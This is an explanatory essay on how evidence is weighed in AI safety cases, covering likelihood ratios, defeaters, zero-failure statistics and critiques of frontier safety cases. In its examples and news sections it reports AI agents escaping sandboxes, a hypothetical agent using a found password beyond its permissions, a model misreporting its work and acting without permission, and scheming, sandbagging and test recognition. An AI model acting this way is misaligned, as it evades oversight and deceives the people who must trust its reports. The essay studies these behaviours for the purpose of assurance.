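# Evidence in AI safety cases, and how to weigh audits, records and reputation

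## What a safety case is and what makes something evidence in it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The company that builds the system usually writes the case before a major decision, such as whether to start up a nuclear plant or release an AI model. A reviewer inside or outside the company examines it before it goes to the decision-maker, often a board of directors or a regulator. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) distinguish four components: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope, meaning the conditions under which the arguments hold.

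A safety case has to reach a conclusion about an outcome, unlike a file of test reports or a checklist of good practice. Even a developer that has followed every design standard and run the best available tests still has to explain why this makes the system safe enough. The developer also bears the burden of proof. According to Buhl and colleagues, the system is assumed to be unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise.

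### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a true-or-false statement that a safety case sets out to support. Evidence is the facts that support the claim, such as test results, and an argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra, traces this scheme to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. In Toulmin's account, people defend an assertion by offering particular facts and relying on some general way of reasoning from facts of that kind to assertions of that kind. They often leave the reasoning unstated, but in a safety case the developer has to write it down so that a reviewer can dispute it.

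In an invented example, a company plans to let an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by operating software) handle its supplier invoices. The agent is allowed to read invoices and contracts and to e-mail suppliers, but only to get invoices ready for payment.

| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | When it handles invoices at this company, the agent stays within its authorised scope. |
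| Argument | The agent can leave its scope by reaching a system that it has no permission to use, or by using a permission that it does have for some other purpose. If neither happens, the top claim is true. |
| Access sub-claim | The access controls keep the agent out of every system that is not on its list. |
| Access test | Engineers send 400 requests from the agent's account to systems that are not on the list. The controls refuse all 400. |
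| Purpose sub-claim | The agent does not use its permitted tools for other purposes. |
| Purpose test | The agent processes 1,000 simulated invoices. In 200 of them, the quickest way to finish breaks the instructions, for instance by sending one supplier another supplier's prices. Reviewers read the logs and find no breach. |

A real case would need a more precise top claim, with a limit on how often or how badly the agent may stray. Buhl and colleagues set such a limit in their sketch for a general-purpose model. They define unacceptable risk as at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. It may not be possible to gather evidence for a probability that small, but a reviewer would know what the developer is claiming.

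The argument row is the easiest to leave out. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise a published AI safety case template that puts evidence directly beneath the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, with no argument between them. The invoice example has the same gap. The 400 refusals support the access sub-claim only if those requests are a fair sample of the ways the agent could reach a forbidden system, and nobody has yet argued that they are.

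### Where safety cases come from

According to Feakins and colleagues, the UK nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. The older way to show safety was to follow set rules of product design. Buhl and colleagues describe how accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s brought it into question in energy, petrochemicals and transport, because it gave companies little reason to assess the safety of their systems as a whole. Bishop and colleagues developed their method at the British firm Adelard, which drew on its assessment in the 1980s of the protection system for the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Aviation regulators also moved towards safety cases. In December 2002 the UK's Civil Aviation Authority introduced a mandatory set of safety objectives, SW 01, for the software used in air traffic services. The Authority sets the goals, and the service provider chooses how to meet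 them and has to convince the Authority that it has done so.

Safety cases have since spread to defence, healthcare and self-driving vehicles. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that they make systems safer, although most practitioners consider them effective. Critics have long complained that safety cases give false assurance and are very hard to write well or to review.

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, began to take up the idea around 2024. That year, in *Safety cases at AISI*, the UK government's AI Security Institute announced a research programme on safety cases and noted that two developers had already included the idea in their plans for more capable models. Anthropic called its version "affirmative cases", and Google DeepMind called for a safety case that a red team, a group assigned to attack the system, had tried to break. The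 Institute's researchers later published partial sketches, including one arguing that a model lacks the ability to cause serious harm through cyberattacks. They also acknowledged that nobody could yet produce a full and correct safety case for a frontier system (Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*).

Interest in safety cases grew in 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The paper called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes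 the company had introduced.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that safety cases in aviation and nuclear engineering rely on well-specified system boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing. AI developers lack these advantages. An engineer who knows how a valve fails can list the tests it needs, but nobody has a comparable list for an AI agent, and researchers still disagree about what evidence its safety case should contain.

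### Direct evidence, backing evidence and indirect assurance

SW 01, part of the Civil Aviation Authority's *Air Traffic Services Safety Requirements* (CAP 670, 2019), divides evidence into two complementary forms. Direct evidence comes from an activity or the behaviour of the software and relates directly to the claim. Backing evidence shows that the direct evidence is "both credible and soundly based".

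In CAP 670's worked example, a provider submits test scripts and test results to show that its software meets the requirements. The results are useless if they belong to another version of the software, so the provider must also claim that they apply to a known version. The direct evidence for this claim is that every item has a unique number and that a checked management system controls the numbers. The backing evidence includes an audit of the numbers and proof of the management system's pedigree.

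So whether evidence counts as direct, in the aviation sense, depends on the claim. A version number is direct evidence about versions, and it also gives a reviewer a reason to trust the test results. Where the claim concerns the behaviour of an AI system, direct evidence is a finding about the system itself, such as the 400 refusals in the access test. Backing evidence is a reason to trust that finding. For the invoice agent it could include:

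- a record that the engineers tested the same model, instructions and tools that the company will deploy;
- logs that nobody could edit afterwards;
- a trial in which the reviewers found breaches that a colleague had planted in the logs.

OpenAI's September guidelines recommend that developers keep transcripts of agents' activity in storage where they can't be changed later, The Indian Express reported in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

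A developer may also offer a certificate, an industry award or a list of publications. These are indirect assurance, meaning signs that someone approves of the developer, its process or its work. Bishop and colleagues class arguments from compliance with standards and from staff skill as only indirectly linked to the desired property. All else being equal, they rank such arguments below statistical reasoning, which they rank below analysis that settles a claim by fixed rules, such as a formal proof. They still see a use for information about process, since it can give confidence that test results are valid.

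A document's title therefore doesn't reliably show its role in a safety case. If an auditor repeats 50 of the 400 access requests, chosen at random, and gets the same refusals, her report is backing evidence for the access test. If she instead certifies that the developer has a written testing procedure, her certificate is indirect assurance, because the developer would hold it even if the invoice agent had failed every test.

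### How far evidence should move a reviewer

Probability theory gives a way to measure that difference. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a claim with a probability of 50% has even odds, or 1 to 1. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. A reviewer who learns of the evidence should update by this rule:

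**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

The prior odds are the odds before the reviewer sees the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards.

Suppose a hypothetical test passes 95% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 95 divided by 20, or 4.75. A reviewer who began at even odds should put the odds that a system that passes is safe at 4.75 to 1, a probability of about 83%. Equivalently, if 100 safe and 100 unsafe systems take the test, 95 safe ones and 20 unsafe ones pass, so about 83% of the 115 that pass are safe.

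The probability that a system is safe after it passes a test depends heavily on the probability before the test. If only one system in ten is safe, the same pass raises the probability from 10% to about 35%, so the system is still probably unsafe. It is therefore a large mistake to read "95%" in a test report as the probability that the system is safe.

The pass rate for unsafe systems matters most, because evidence of safety is worth little if an unsafe system would have produced it too. If the developer improves the test until every safe system passes, the ratio rises only from 4.75 to 5. If the developer instead makes the test harder for unsafe systems, so that 5% of them pass rather than 20%, the ratio rises to 19, and a pass moves even odds to a 95% probability that the system is safe. If unsafe systems pass as often as safe ones, the ratio is 1 and a pass gives the reviewer no reason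 to change her estimate, however demanding the test looks.

Backing evidence matters for the same reason. In the original test, the reviewer might see a one-in-four chance that the engineers tested an older version of the system, which would pass 95% of the time whatever the new version is like. If the new version were unsafe, the reviewer would then see a pass about 39% of the time instead of 20%. The ratio would fall to about 2.5, and a pass would raise the probability that the new version is safe from 50% to only 71%. A reliable record showing that the engineers tested the new version would restore the 83%, even though the record contains no information about how the system behaves.

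The AI Security Institute applies similar reasoning, without the arithmetic, to red teams. An idle or unskilled team would fail to break even a weak safety measure, so a red team's failure supports the safety case only if there is reason to think its search was reliable, for instance because the team was capable and had a strong incentive to succeed.

Few of these probabilities are known for AI systems. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues list how to quantify confidence in an argument among their open problems, and a ratio calculated to two decimal places from guesses would be falsely precise. A reviewer can still ask how often an unsafe system would have produced the same result, and a developer who can't answer has not yet shown that its evidence carries much weight. The rule covers one piece of evidence at a time, and multiplying the ratios of several results takes extra care because the results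 may share a weakness.

### Defeaters and counter-evidence

A defeater is a specific reason why a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument might fail. In the invoice example, one defeater of the purpose test is that the agent may recognise the simulated invoices as a test and behave better than it would at work. Another defeater is that the argument lists only two ways of leaving the authorised scope, so the top claim could be false even if both tests were flawless. For example, the agent could e-mail an employee and persuade her to open the payroll system on its behalf.

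Specific defeaters are more useful than general doubt because someone can investigate them. The developer can look for signs that the agent recognises tests. OpenAI's guidelines, as The Indian Express reported them, ask developers to track this and to set thresholds that block further progress. The developer can also estimate how much a defeater would weaken the evidence. In the illustrative test, suppose that half of all unsafe systems recognise the test and behave well until it ends. All of those pass, along with a fifth of the rest, so 60% of unsafe systems pass. The likelihood ratio drops from 4.75 to about 1.6, and a pass raises the probability that the system is safe from 50% to 61%.

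Counter-evidence is a finding that counts against a claim in the safety case. Unlike a defeater, which is a possibility until someone checks it, counter-evidence has already been observed. Reviewers weigh it by the same rule, with a likelihood ratio below 1. In the illustration, 5% of safe systems and 80% of unsafe ones fail the test, so a failure has a ratio of one sixteenth and lowers a 50% probability that the system is safe to about 6%. With these numbers, a failure shifts the reviewer's odds much more than a pass does.

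The AI Security Institute expects developers to look for signs that a system is unsafe and for "countercases" to their own arguments. Its term "negative evidence" includes counter-evidence, but also a red team's failure to break a safety measure, which supports the developer's case.

Suppose during a two-week pilot the invoice agent opens a payroll folder with a password it found in an old e-mail. This is counter-evidence to the access sub-claim. It also exposes a gap in the access test, because the engineers sent all 400 requests with the agent's own credentials. The company can delete the password, add stolen credentials to the test and run it again. Even if the new test goes well, the pilot finding should stay in the safety case, because a reviewer needs to know that the first test would have produced the same 400 refusals whether or not the password was in the mailbox.

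## Which kinds of evidence an AI safety case should contain

The evidence that a safety case needs depends on the argument its developer makes. Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted the possible arguments about advanced AI into four types in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (2024):

- Inability: the system can't cause a catastrophe, even if someone wants it to.
- Control: the system might be able to cause one, but measures around it, such as monitoring and restricted access, would stop it.
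- Trustworthiness: the system could cause one despite those measures, but it will behave as its developer intends.
- Deference: AI advisers that have earned trust judge the system to be safe.

In the invoice example, the access test supports a control argument and the purpose test supports a trustworthiness argument. Deference is meant for systems much more powerful than today's, and it depends on a trustworthiness argument about the advisers.

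Buhl and colleagues expect developers to change their arguments as models improve. For the models of 2024, a developer could argue that they were unable to cause a catastrophe. For significantly more dangerous models, it would have to show that its safeguards work or that the model won't use its capabilities to cause a catastrophe. In 2024 Anthropic published sketches of safety cases for that later stage. They describe a hypothetical model whose developers can't rule out that it could cause a catastrophe, undermine monitoring or deliberately underperform on capability tests.

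*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* reviews 112 studies and sorts evidence into seven overlapping families. The largest, empirical evidence, includes nearly every kind of test. A reviewer has to divide it further, because tests of a model's capabilities, its safeguards and its tendencies support different claims.

### Hazard analysis

A hazard analysis is a systematic search for hazards, which are potential sources of harm, and for the events through which they could hurt someone. Analysts also estimate the risk of each harm by combining its probability with its severity. An analyst who asked what the invoice agent can read might have listed passwords in old e-mails as a hazard before the agent found one.

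A hazard analysis can support the claim that the developer searched thoroughly for dangers and assigned a control to each one it found. Developers misuse it when they claim that the list is complete, or that the controls work because every hazard has one. The evidence behind the analysis is a record of who took part, which version of the system and which setting they studied, and what they left out. Clymer and colleagues, for example, confine their framework to catastrophes that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal, a well-known hazard in AI, would then count as a hazard only if it could cause that much damage. They recommend a hazard log, a running record of each hazard and the action taken against it. A reviewer can use the log to check whether the developer updated its analysis after an incident.

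### Capability tests

A capability test measures what a model can do when someone tries hard to make it succeed. If a skilled team gives a model the tools, extra training and repeated attempts an attacker would have, and the model still can't carry out the first steps of a cyberattack, the result supports an inability claim for that kind of attack.

A model that fails a task in testing may only need a better prompt or better software around it, but people often mistake the failure for a limit of the model. A capable model may also fail deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. The developer therefore needs to document how hard the testers tried to get the model to succeed, check for sandbagging, and explain why the test tasks resemble the real ones.

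Capability tests also help determine what other evidence a developer must provide. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until the company has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model reaches a "Critical" threshold, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

### Tests of safeguards

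A safeguard may be a filter on requests, a monitor that checks the model's actions, or a sandbox (a closed computing environment that limits what the model can reach). A test can support the claim that one safeguard stops a certain kind of attempt, but it can't show that the model is harmless, and it provides little evidence about attempts that nobody made. OpenAI wrote in November that the Hugging Face incident showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone. Its strongest models now repeatedly try to reach the live internet, cross security boundaries and contact agents that the sandbox should keep apart from them. To rely on a test, a reviewer needs evidence that the attackers in it were at least as capable as the model the safeguard must contain, and that they attacked the set-up the company actually uses.

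A refusal is evidence about a safeguard if a filter blocked the dangerous request, and about the model if the model declined because of its training. *A Structured Approach* therefore classes the resulting claims separately. A developer that tests the model and filter together can't tell which one caused a refusal, so the result may no longer hold if either is replaced.

### Assessments of the model's dispositions

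A disposition is what a model tends to do when it could do something else. Tests of dispositions support claims about how often a model deceives its users or exceeds its permissions in situations like those in the test. People often stretch the results into claims about the model's goals in general. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, in which a training method cut scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Scheming means covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. Both rates were measured in tests, so to claim that the lower one applies to real work, a developer needs evidence that the model couldn't tell the tests from real work, that the scenarios cover the intended use, and that the graders catch the misconduct they look for.

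A bad result is usually more informative than a good one, since an unsafe model may behave well during a test, while a safe one has little reason to deceive anyone. In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after such tests. Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes The Wall Street Journal's report that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and that it went ahead with tasks without asking for permission.

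### Study of model internals

Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model, can support a claim about why a model behaves as it does, for instance that it refuses a request because it recognises the danger and not because of a single forbidden word. The most common misuse is to search a model for signs of deception, find none and conclude that it isn't deceptive. Researchers first need to show that their method finds deception where it exists. One way is to train a model to deceive, then check whether a second team can use the method to pick it out from other models without being told which is which.

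Mechanistic evidence is still rare. In the classification by *A Structured Approach*, about 40 studies explicitly use empirical evidence and six use mechanistic evidence. For now, a developer can use findings about a model's internals to support or challenge the results of a behavioural test, but would struggle to rest a whole case on them.

### Operating data

Logs, incident reports and monitoring records show how a system has behaved in real work. They support claims about which failures have occurred and whether people use the system as the developer assumed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company observed new kinds of failure during limited internal use of a model for long-running tasks, which its pre-deployment evaluations had missed. The company paused access and built new evaluations from the failures before restoring limited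 access.

A log with no recorded failures usually covers far too little use to prove that a rare disaster won't happen. A safety case that relies on such a log should also include evidence that the monitoring would have detected a failure, and that neither the system nor its use has changed. A company that rents its model from a supplier may be unable to show that the system is unchanged, since the supplier can update the model without notice.

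### Records of how the system was built

Build records document a model's training data, reward rules and versions, and the developer's decisions. They can support the claim that the developer trained the model as planned, but people often go further and use them to argue that the model is safe.

OpenAI advises developers to hide a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before it acts, from the automated graders that score the model in training. Otherwise the model might learn to write reasoning that pleases the graders, and monitors could no longer rely on it. OpenAI disclosed that graders had accidentally seen the chain of thought during the training of several of its models, including GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear loss of monitorability, which is how reliably a monitor can detect misconduct from a model's reasoning and actions, but it could not rule out effects that are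 harder to measure. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the safety research group Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. Training records could show that the accident had happened, but OpenAI had to examine the models to find out whether it had done damage.

Build records need supporting evidence of their own. A reviewer should ask whether anyone could have altered the records later and whether she would notice if some were missing.

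### Expert judgement

Experts can estimate how likely a hazard is when there is little data, and they can judge whether a test resembles the danger it is meant to measure. For example, a biologist may know that a model's answers leave out the hardest part of a laboratory procedure. Developers misuse expert judgement when they substitute it for a test they could have run, or treat agreement among colleagues as independent confirmation. Expert judgement carries more weight if the experts gave their estimates separately, wrote down their reasons and have a record of being right about similar questions.

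### Comparisons and proofs

*A Structured Approach* treats two further methods as separate families. One is comparative evidence, which measures a system against a human or an older system. If the invoice agent leaked fewer prices than the clerks it replaces, that would support the claim that it is no worse than they were. It would not show that the agent is safe, because nobody had established that the clerks were safe. The review found that studies often rely on such a baseline without stating how well it had been assured.

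Formal methods prove mathematically that a design has a certain property. Feakins and colleagues doubt that these methods can work on general-purpose neural networks. A developer could still use a proof for simpler software around the model, such as the access controls, as long as it doesn't present this as a proof about the model.

### Evidence about the product and evidence about the process

Long before language models had safety cases, software engineers disagreed about whether good working practice is evidence of a safe product. Many safety standards treated it as evidence. They defined Safety Integrity Levels, which grade how much a function must reduce risk, and prescribed development techniques for each level. A company that used the techniques could then claim that level for its software.

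Rob Weaver, John McDermid and Tim Kelly of the University of York opposed relying mainly on prescribed techniques as evidence of safety in *Software Safety Arguments* (2002). Nobody had shown a dependable link between those techniques and the absence of dangerous faults, so they wanted the argument to start from the ways the software could contribute to a hazard and give evidence about each. They kept evidence about the process only as backing. A committee of the US National Research Council took a similar view in *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007). It called for explicit claims backed by evidence, and it considered neither testing alone nor following a process sufficient for software that has to be highly dependable. The committee still valued a rigorous process as backing for the tests and analyses.

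Process evidence is usually weak by itself because its likelihood ratio is close to 1. Suppose the developers of 90% of safe agents and 70% of unsafe agents follow a written training procedure. Compliance then has a ratio of about 1.3 and raises a 50% probability that an agent is safe to only 56%.

The division is less sharp when engineers understand what a design decision does. An aircraft designer who adds a second hydraulic line can calculate how it changes the chance of losing control, so a record of that decision is evidence about the aircraft itself. Developers of AI models can seldom calculate the effect of a training decision. OpenAI's grading accident broke a sensible rule, but the company found no clear effect, and a developer that keeps every rule might still produce a deceptive model. Build records for an AI model therefore serve mainly as backing evidence, though they can also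 directly support a few claims about the training itself.

### The York critique

Feakins and colleagues, also at York, argue that researchers on frontier AI have borrowed the safety case without most of the method behind it. Clymer's paper and Buhl's both recommend safety cases partly because other industries use them, which is a sound reason only if those industries' methods carry over too. Clymer and colleagues deliberately focus on the decision to deploy a model. Feakins and colleagues object that a developer could then build the model first, fail to find a problem with it and call it safe. In aviation, they write, a system is safe because of the engineering decisions behind it, and passing its tests is only one of many steps. They also note that none of the 13 AI safety documents they list had been formally peer reviewed.

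Their alternative starts from hazards and follows each one through the system's whole life. The developer first tries to eliminate the hazard, then reduces any risk that remains, and finally names a person to decide whether to accept what is left. In one example, a model has learnt about chemical and biological weapons from training data that is too large to clean completely. The developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests. Because that training is imperfect, the developer also teaches it to reason about safety rules, and then documents the remaining risk.

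British regulators let the person responsible for a risk stop reducing it once it is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Feakins and colleagues suggest this rule for frontier AI, although they observe that the severity of an existential catastrophe appears to be infinite. The rule gives little help in that case, because no finite cost is grossly disproportionate to an infinite harm.

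Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, describe how such a case could fit together. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The case has four linked arguments:

- an ethics argument, which weighs safety against values such as fairness and human autonomy;
- a system argument about everything around the model, including equipment, procedures and human oversight;
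- an argument about any model that the developer trained for one purpose, such as spotting pedestrians;
- an argument about any general-purpose model, with evidence from evaluations, audits and red teams.

In one hospital example, an AI system recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One clinical hazard is that it recommends a drug that raises blood pressure for a patient whose blood pressure is already high. The developer has to connect that hazard to a technical measure, in this case penalizing such recommendations during training. A test score for the model alone would not show that connection.

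Clymer and colleagues wrote that developers could adapt their framework to decisions about continuing training, which partly answers the criticism that they start too late. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that separate cases for separate stages would hide how the stages affect one another. They also credit Buhl and colleagues with briefly discussing the system's whole life.

A stronger reply is that the first hazard analysis is bound to have gaps, because the developer of a frontier model discovers many of its capabilities only after training, as *A Structured Approach* emphasises. Feakins and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows which hazardous events a frontier safety case should cover. Their method allows for this by continuing the analysis throughout the system's life, but the developer then depends on the capability and disposition tests that the AI researchers have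 been designing.

Habli and colleagues also argue that a general-purpose model can't cause harm on its own. They give the example of a model that helps a novice develop a biological weapon, where the harm also requires a hostile person with the necessary resources. This holds for misuse, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone misusing them. The agents needed tools and a gap in their sandbox, so the incident still supports the York group's demand to examine the whole system. It also shows that the examination has to begin before there is any customer or product.

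The York group has the better argument on timing. The review of 112 studies supports its position, since at most a tenth of them connect safety claims to monitoring and decisions after deployment. Many also omit how independent, recent or reproducible their evidence is.

### What developers now supply

OpenAI's September guidelines apply the safety case to training, but only to reinforcement learning. The Indian Express reported that they don't cover internal or external deployment. Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure. The documentation covers alignment training, containment and live monitoring. Someone from another team then looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk separately, and writes a dissent report that the training team has to answer. The case goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and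 the head of safety, any of whom can veto the training run. If a new finding might invalidate the case, the company should be ready to pause all affected runs.

The dissent report is a promising way to collect defeaters. The rest of the procedure is mostly rules for the process, and a reviewer would still need its findings. OpenAI has brought in four outside organisations to examine some of those findings. One of them, Apollo Research, will assess four claims about subversion, meaning covert work against the developer's intentions. Zvi quotes the claims in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

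| Claim that Apollo will assess | Main evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not incentivise subversion. | Build records | The model may have learnt subversion without any reward for it. |
| Strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit subversion. | Disposition assessments | The model may recognise the tests. |
| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use. | Operating data | Monitors may have missed an attempt. |
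| Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. | Tests of safeguards | The model may not write its reasoning down. |

Anthropic supplies its evidence mainly in system cards and risk reports. A system card accompanies a new model and describes its test results and safeguards. Feakins and colleagues see such cards as implicit arguments about risk, so the reader has to work out which claim each result supports. A risk report comes closer to a safety case because it combines the evidence into an estimate of the danger. In a 2025 pilot report, Anthropic judged the risk of sabotage by its models to be very low but not negligible.

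Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research prefers risk reports to safety cases. In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025), he warned that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", since a company trying to show that its system is safe has a reason to scrutinise its own argument less strictly. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development, and that he is describing what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that merely confirms a decision. Both sides want unfavourable evidence included. One advantage of a risk report is that a company can complete it even if it concludes that the risk is too high.

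Greenblatt also doubts that companies will produce the strongest kind of safety case in time. In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if timelines are short* (2025), he considers what would happen if AI systems overtook human experts within a few years. A high-assurance case would have to show in detail that the risk of a catastrophe is very low. Developers don't yet have the methods for this, and to create them a company would probably have to halt its progress for a long time while its rivals carried on.

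He distinguishes having enough evidence from having evidence that outsiders can check. A company's researchers might have good grounds for thinking a model safe after months of work with it, but those grounds may lie in scattered experiments, confidential data and their own experience. Outsiders would have to take the company's word for it. Making such evidence checkable takes more work, and confidentiality can limit how much outsiders get to see. Apollo, for example, is not allowed to publish information from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

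OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, which bears on Greenblatt's premise about competition because it shows that a leading developer is willing to stop for at least a short time. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the company cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing as a reason for common standards. It proposed that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems, starting with whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Without a common definition of good evidence, each developer decides for itself when its evidence is sufficient. OpenAI has argued that international standards can create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

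## What tests and a clean operating record can show

Much of the direct evidence in an AI safety case is a count of trials in which nothing went wrong. In the invoice example, 200 of the simulated invoices tempted the agent to break its instructions, and the reviewers found no breach. This result limits how often the agent can be giving in to such temptations, but it can't establish that the agent never does, which is what the company would like to conclude.

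### The zero-failure rule

If a system fails each trial independently with probability p, it gets through n trials without failing with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. An agent that gives in to 1% of temptations would resist 200 in a row about 13% of the time, so a reviewer who sees such a record can't dismiss a 1% rate, but she can dismiss a 3% rate, which would produce the same record only about 0.2% of the time.

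Statisticians conventionally draw the line at 5%. They look for the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So n × p is about 3, and

**95% upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3/n**

For the invoice agent, the bound is 3/200, or 1.5%. If the company receives 10,000 tempting invoices a year, the agent could still commit up to about 150 breaches a year despite its clean test. The company would need about 30,000 clean trials to claim a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, because ln 0.01 is about −4.6.

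| Claimed limit on the failure rate | Clean trials for 95% confidence | Clean trials for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 |

The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, a run this clean would happen less than 5% of the time. People often misread it as the probability that the true rate lies below the bound.

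A clean run is weaker evidence against rare failures than against common ones. The 200 clean trials favour an agent that never gives in to temptation over one that gives in 1% of the time, by a likelihood ratio of about 7.5. If the second agent gives in only once in 1,000 times, the ratio falls to about 1.2, so the trials barely help distinguish the two.

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the developer would need about 47,000 trials to support a claim of 1 in 10,000. Developers usually fix the fault instead and carry on counting, and Daniels and Tudor (2022) explain why that is a mistake in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. If engineers run a program for 10,000 hours, see ten failures and repair each fault, they finish with no known faults, just as they would after 10,000 hours without a failure. But they should expect more failures from undiscovered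 faults than if the run had been clean. The repaired program is also a new version, so its count starts at zero.

### "Proven in use"

Engineers apply the same reasoning to systems that have been in use for years. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, calls a component "proven in use" if its operating history is good enough to justify using it somewhere else. A textbook chapter, *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, shows that it takes nearly 500,000 hours without a failure to be 99% confident that software fails no more than once in 100,000 hours on average. A single copy would need more than 50 years to run that long. Yet one failure every 100,000 hours is the lowest reliability that the standard recognises for critical hardware, and software that only just achieved it would have a 37% chance of running for its next 100,000 hours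 without failing.

The number of clean hours needed grows in proportion to the reliability claimed. According to the figures Daniels and Tudor reproduce, the standard's highest grade allows a continuously running system between one and ten dangerous failures per billion hours. A developer needs about 3 billion clean hours for 95% confidence, or more than 340,000 years for a single copy. Daniels and Tudor report that Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a more general conclusion in 1993, that nobody can confirm quantitatively that a software-based system has reached the extremely high dependability some uses demand.

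Some of the limits proposed for frontier AI are far stricter than a clean operating record could support. Buhl and colleagues set theirs at a one-in-ten-million chance of a catastrophe per year. A developer would need about 30 million years of clean operation to establish this from its record alone.

A company with millions of users can build a long operating record quickly by adding up the hours run by every copy of its system, but Daniels and Tudor object that a million copies running for an hour each give no confidence that one copy will run for two hours without failing. They imagine a program with a counter that overflows after 65,535 runs, so it works perfectly until then and is certain to fail on the next run. In another example, a program that mishandles 29 February starts work on 1 March 2016. By the end of 28 February 2020 it has a clean record of 35,040 hours, and it fails the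 next day. An AI agent that works on one task for weeks accumulates notes, files and half-finished plans, so thousands of short sessions are weak evidence of how it will behave in its third week.

Daniels and Tudor reject failure rates for most software. They argue that metal parts wear out at rates engineers can measure, whereas a program that fails in certain circumstances will fail whenever those circumstances recur. Peter Ladkin and Littlewood, whom they criticise, accept this but reply that nobody can predict when the input that causes the failure will arrive, so the failures can still be treated as random. The reply is stronger for language models than for ordinary software, because a model usually chooses its words partly at random and may fail on one run and succeed on the next with the same request. But the leap-day example still applies, because a model that misbehaves only when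 it meets a rare trigger will have a clean record until then.

Littlewood and John Rushby found a way to support stronger claims with less testing, at least for some designs. They considered a system with a complex main channel and a very simple backup, whose main job is to bring the system to a safe state if the main channel fails dangerously. In the chapter's example, the main channel fails in 1 case in 1,000 and there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the backup is flawed, so together they would fail about once in a million cases. The assessor then has to add the chance that a single cause, such as a misunderstood requirement, defeats both. The British nuclear industry doesn't accept a figure below 1 in 100,000 for this chance, which makes up nearly all of the final figure of about 1.1 in 100,000. A developer could use the method for an AI agent only if there were a state that was always safe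 and a completely reliable way to tell when the agent had failed.

Whether the trials come from a laboratory or from daily work, a developer can apply the zero-failure rule to future use only under four conditions:

- The trials resemble the intended use.
- The system behaves in the trials as it would in use.
- The tested system is the one in use.
- Someone notices every failure.

According to the chapter, lowering the stated confidence a little does not make up for a small departure from one of these, because software contains many decision points where a slightly different input can produce completely different behaviour. Daniels and Tudor cite the Ariane 5 rocket, where a small change in conditions from those of Ariane 4 had a catastrophic effect on the software's behaviour.

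### Short tests and long conversations

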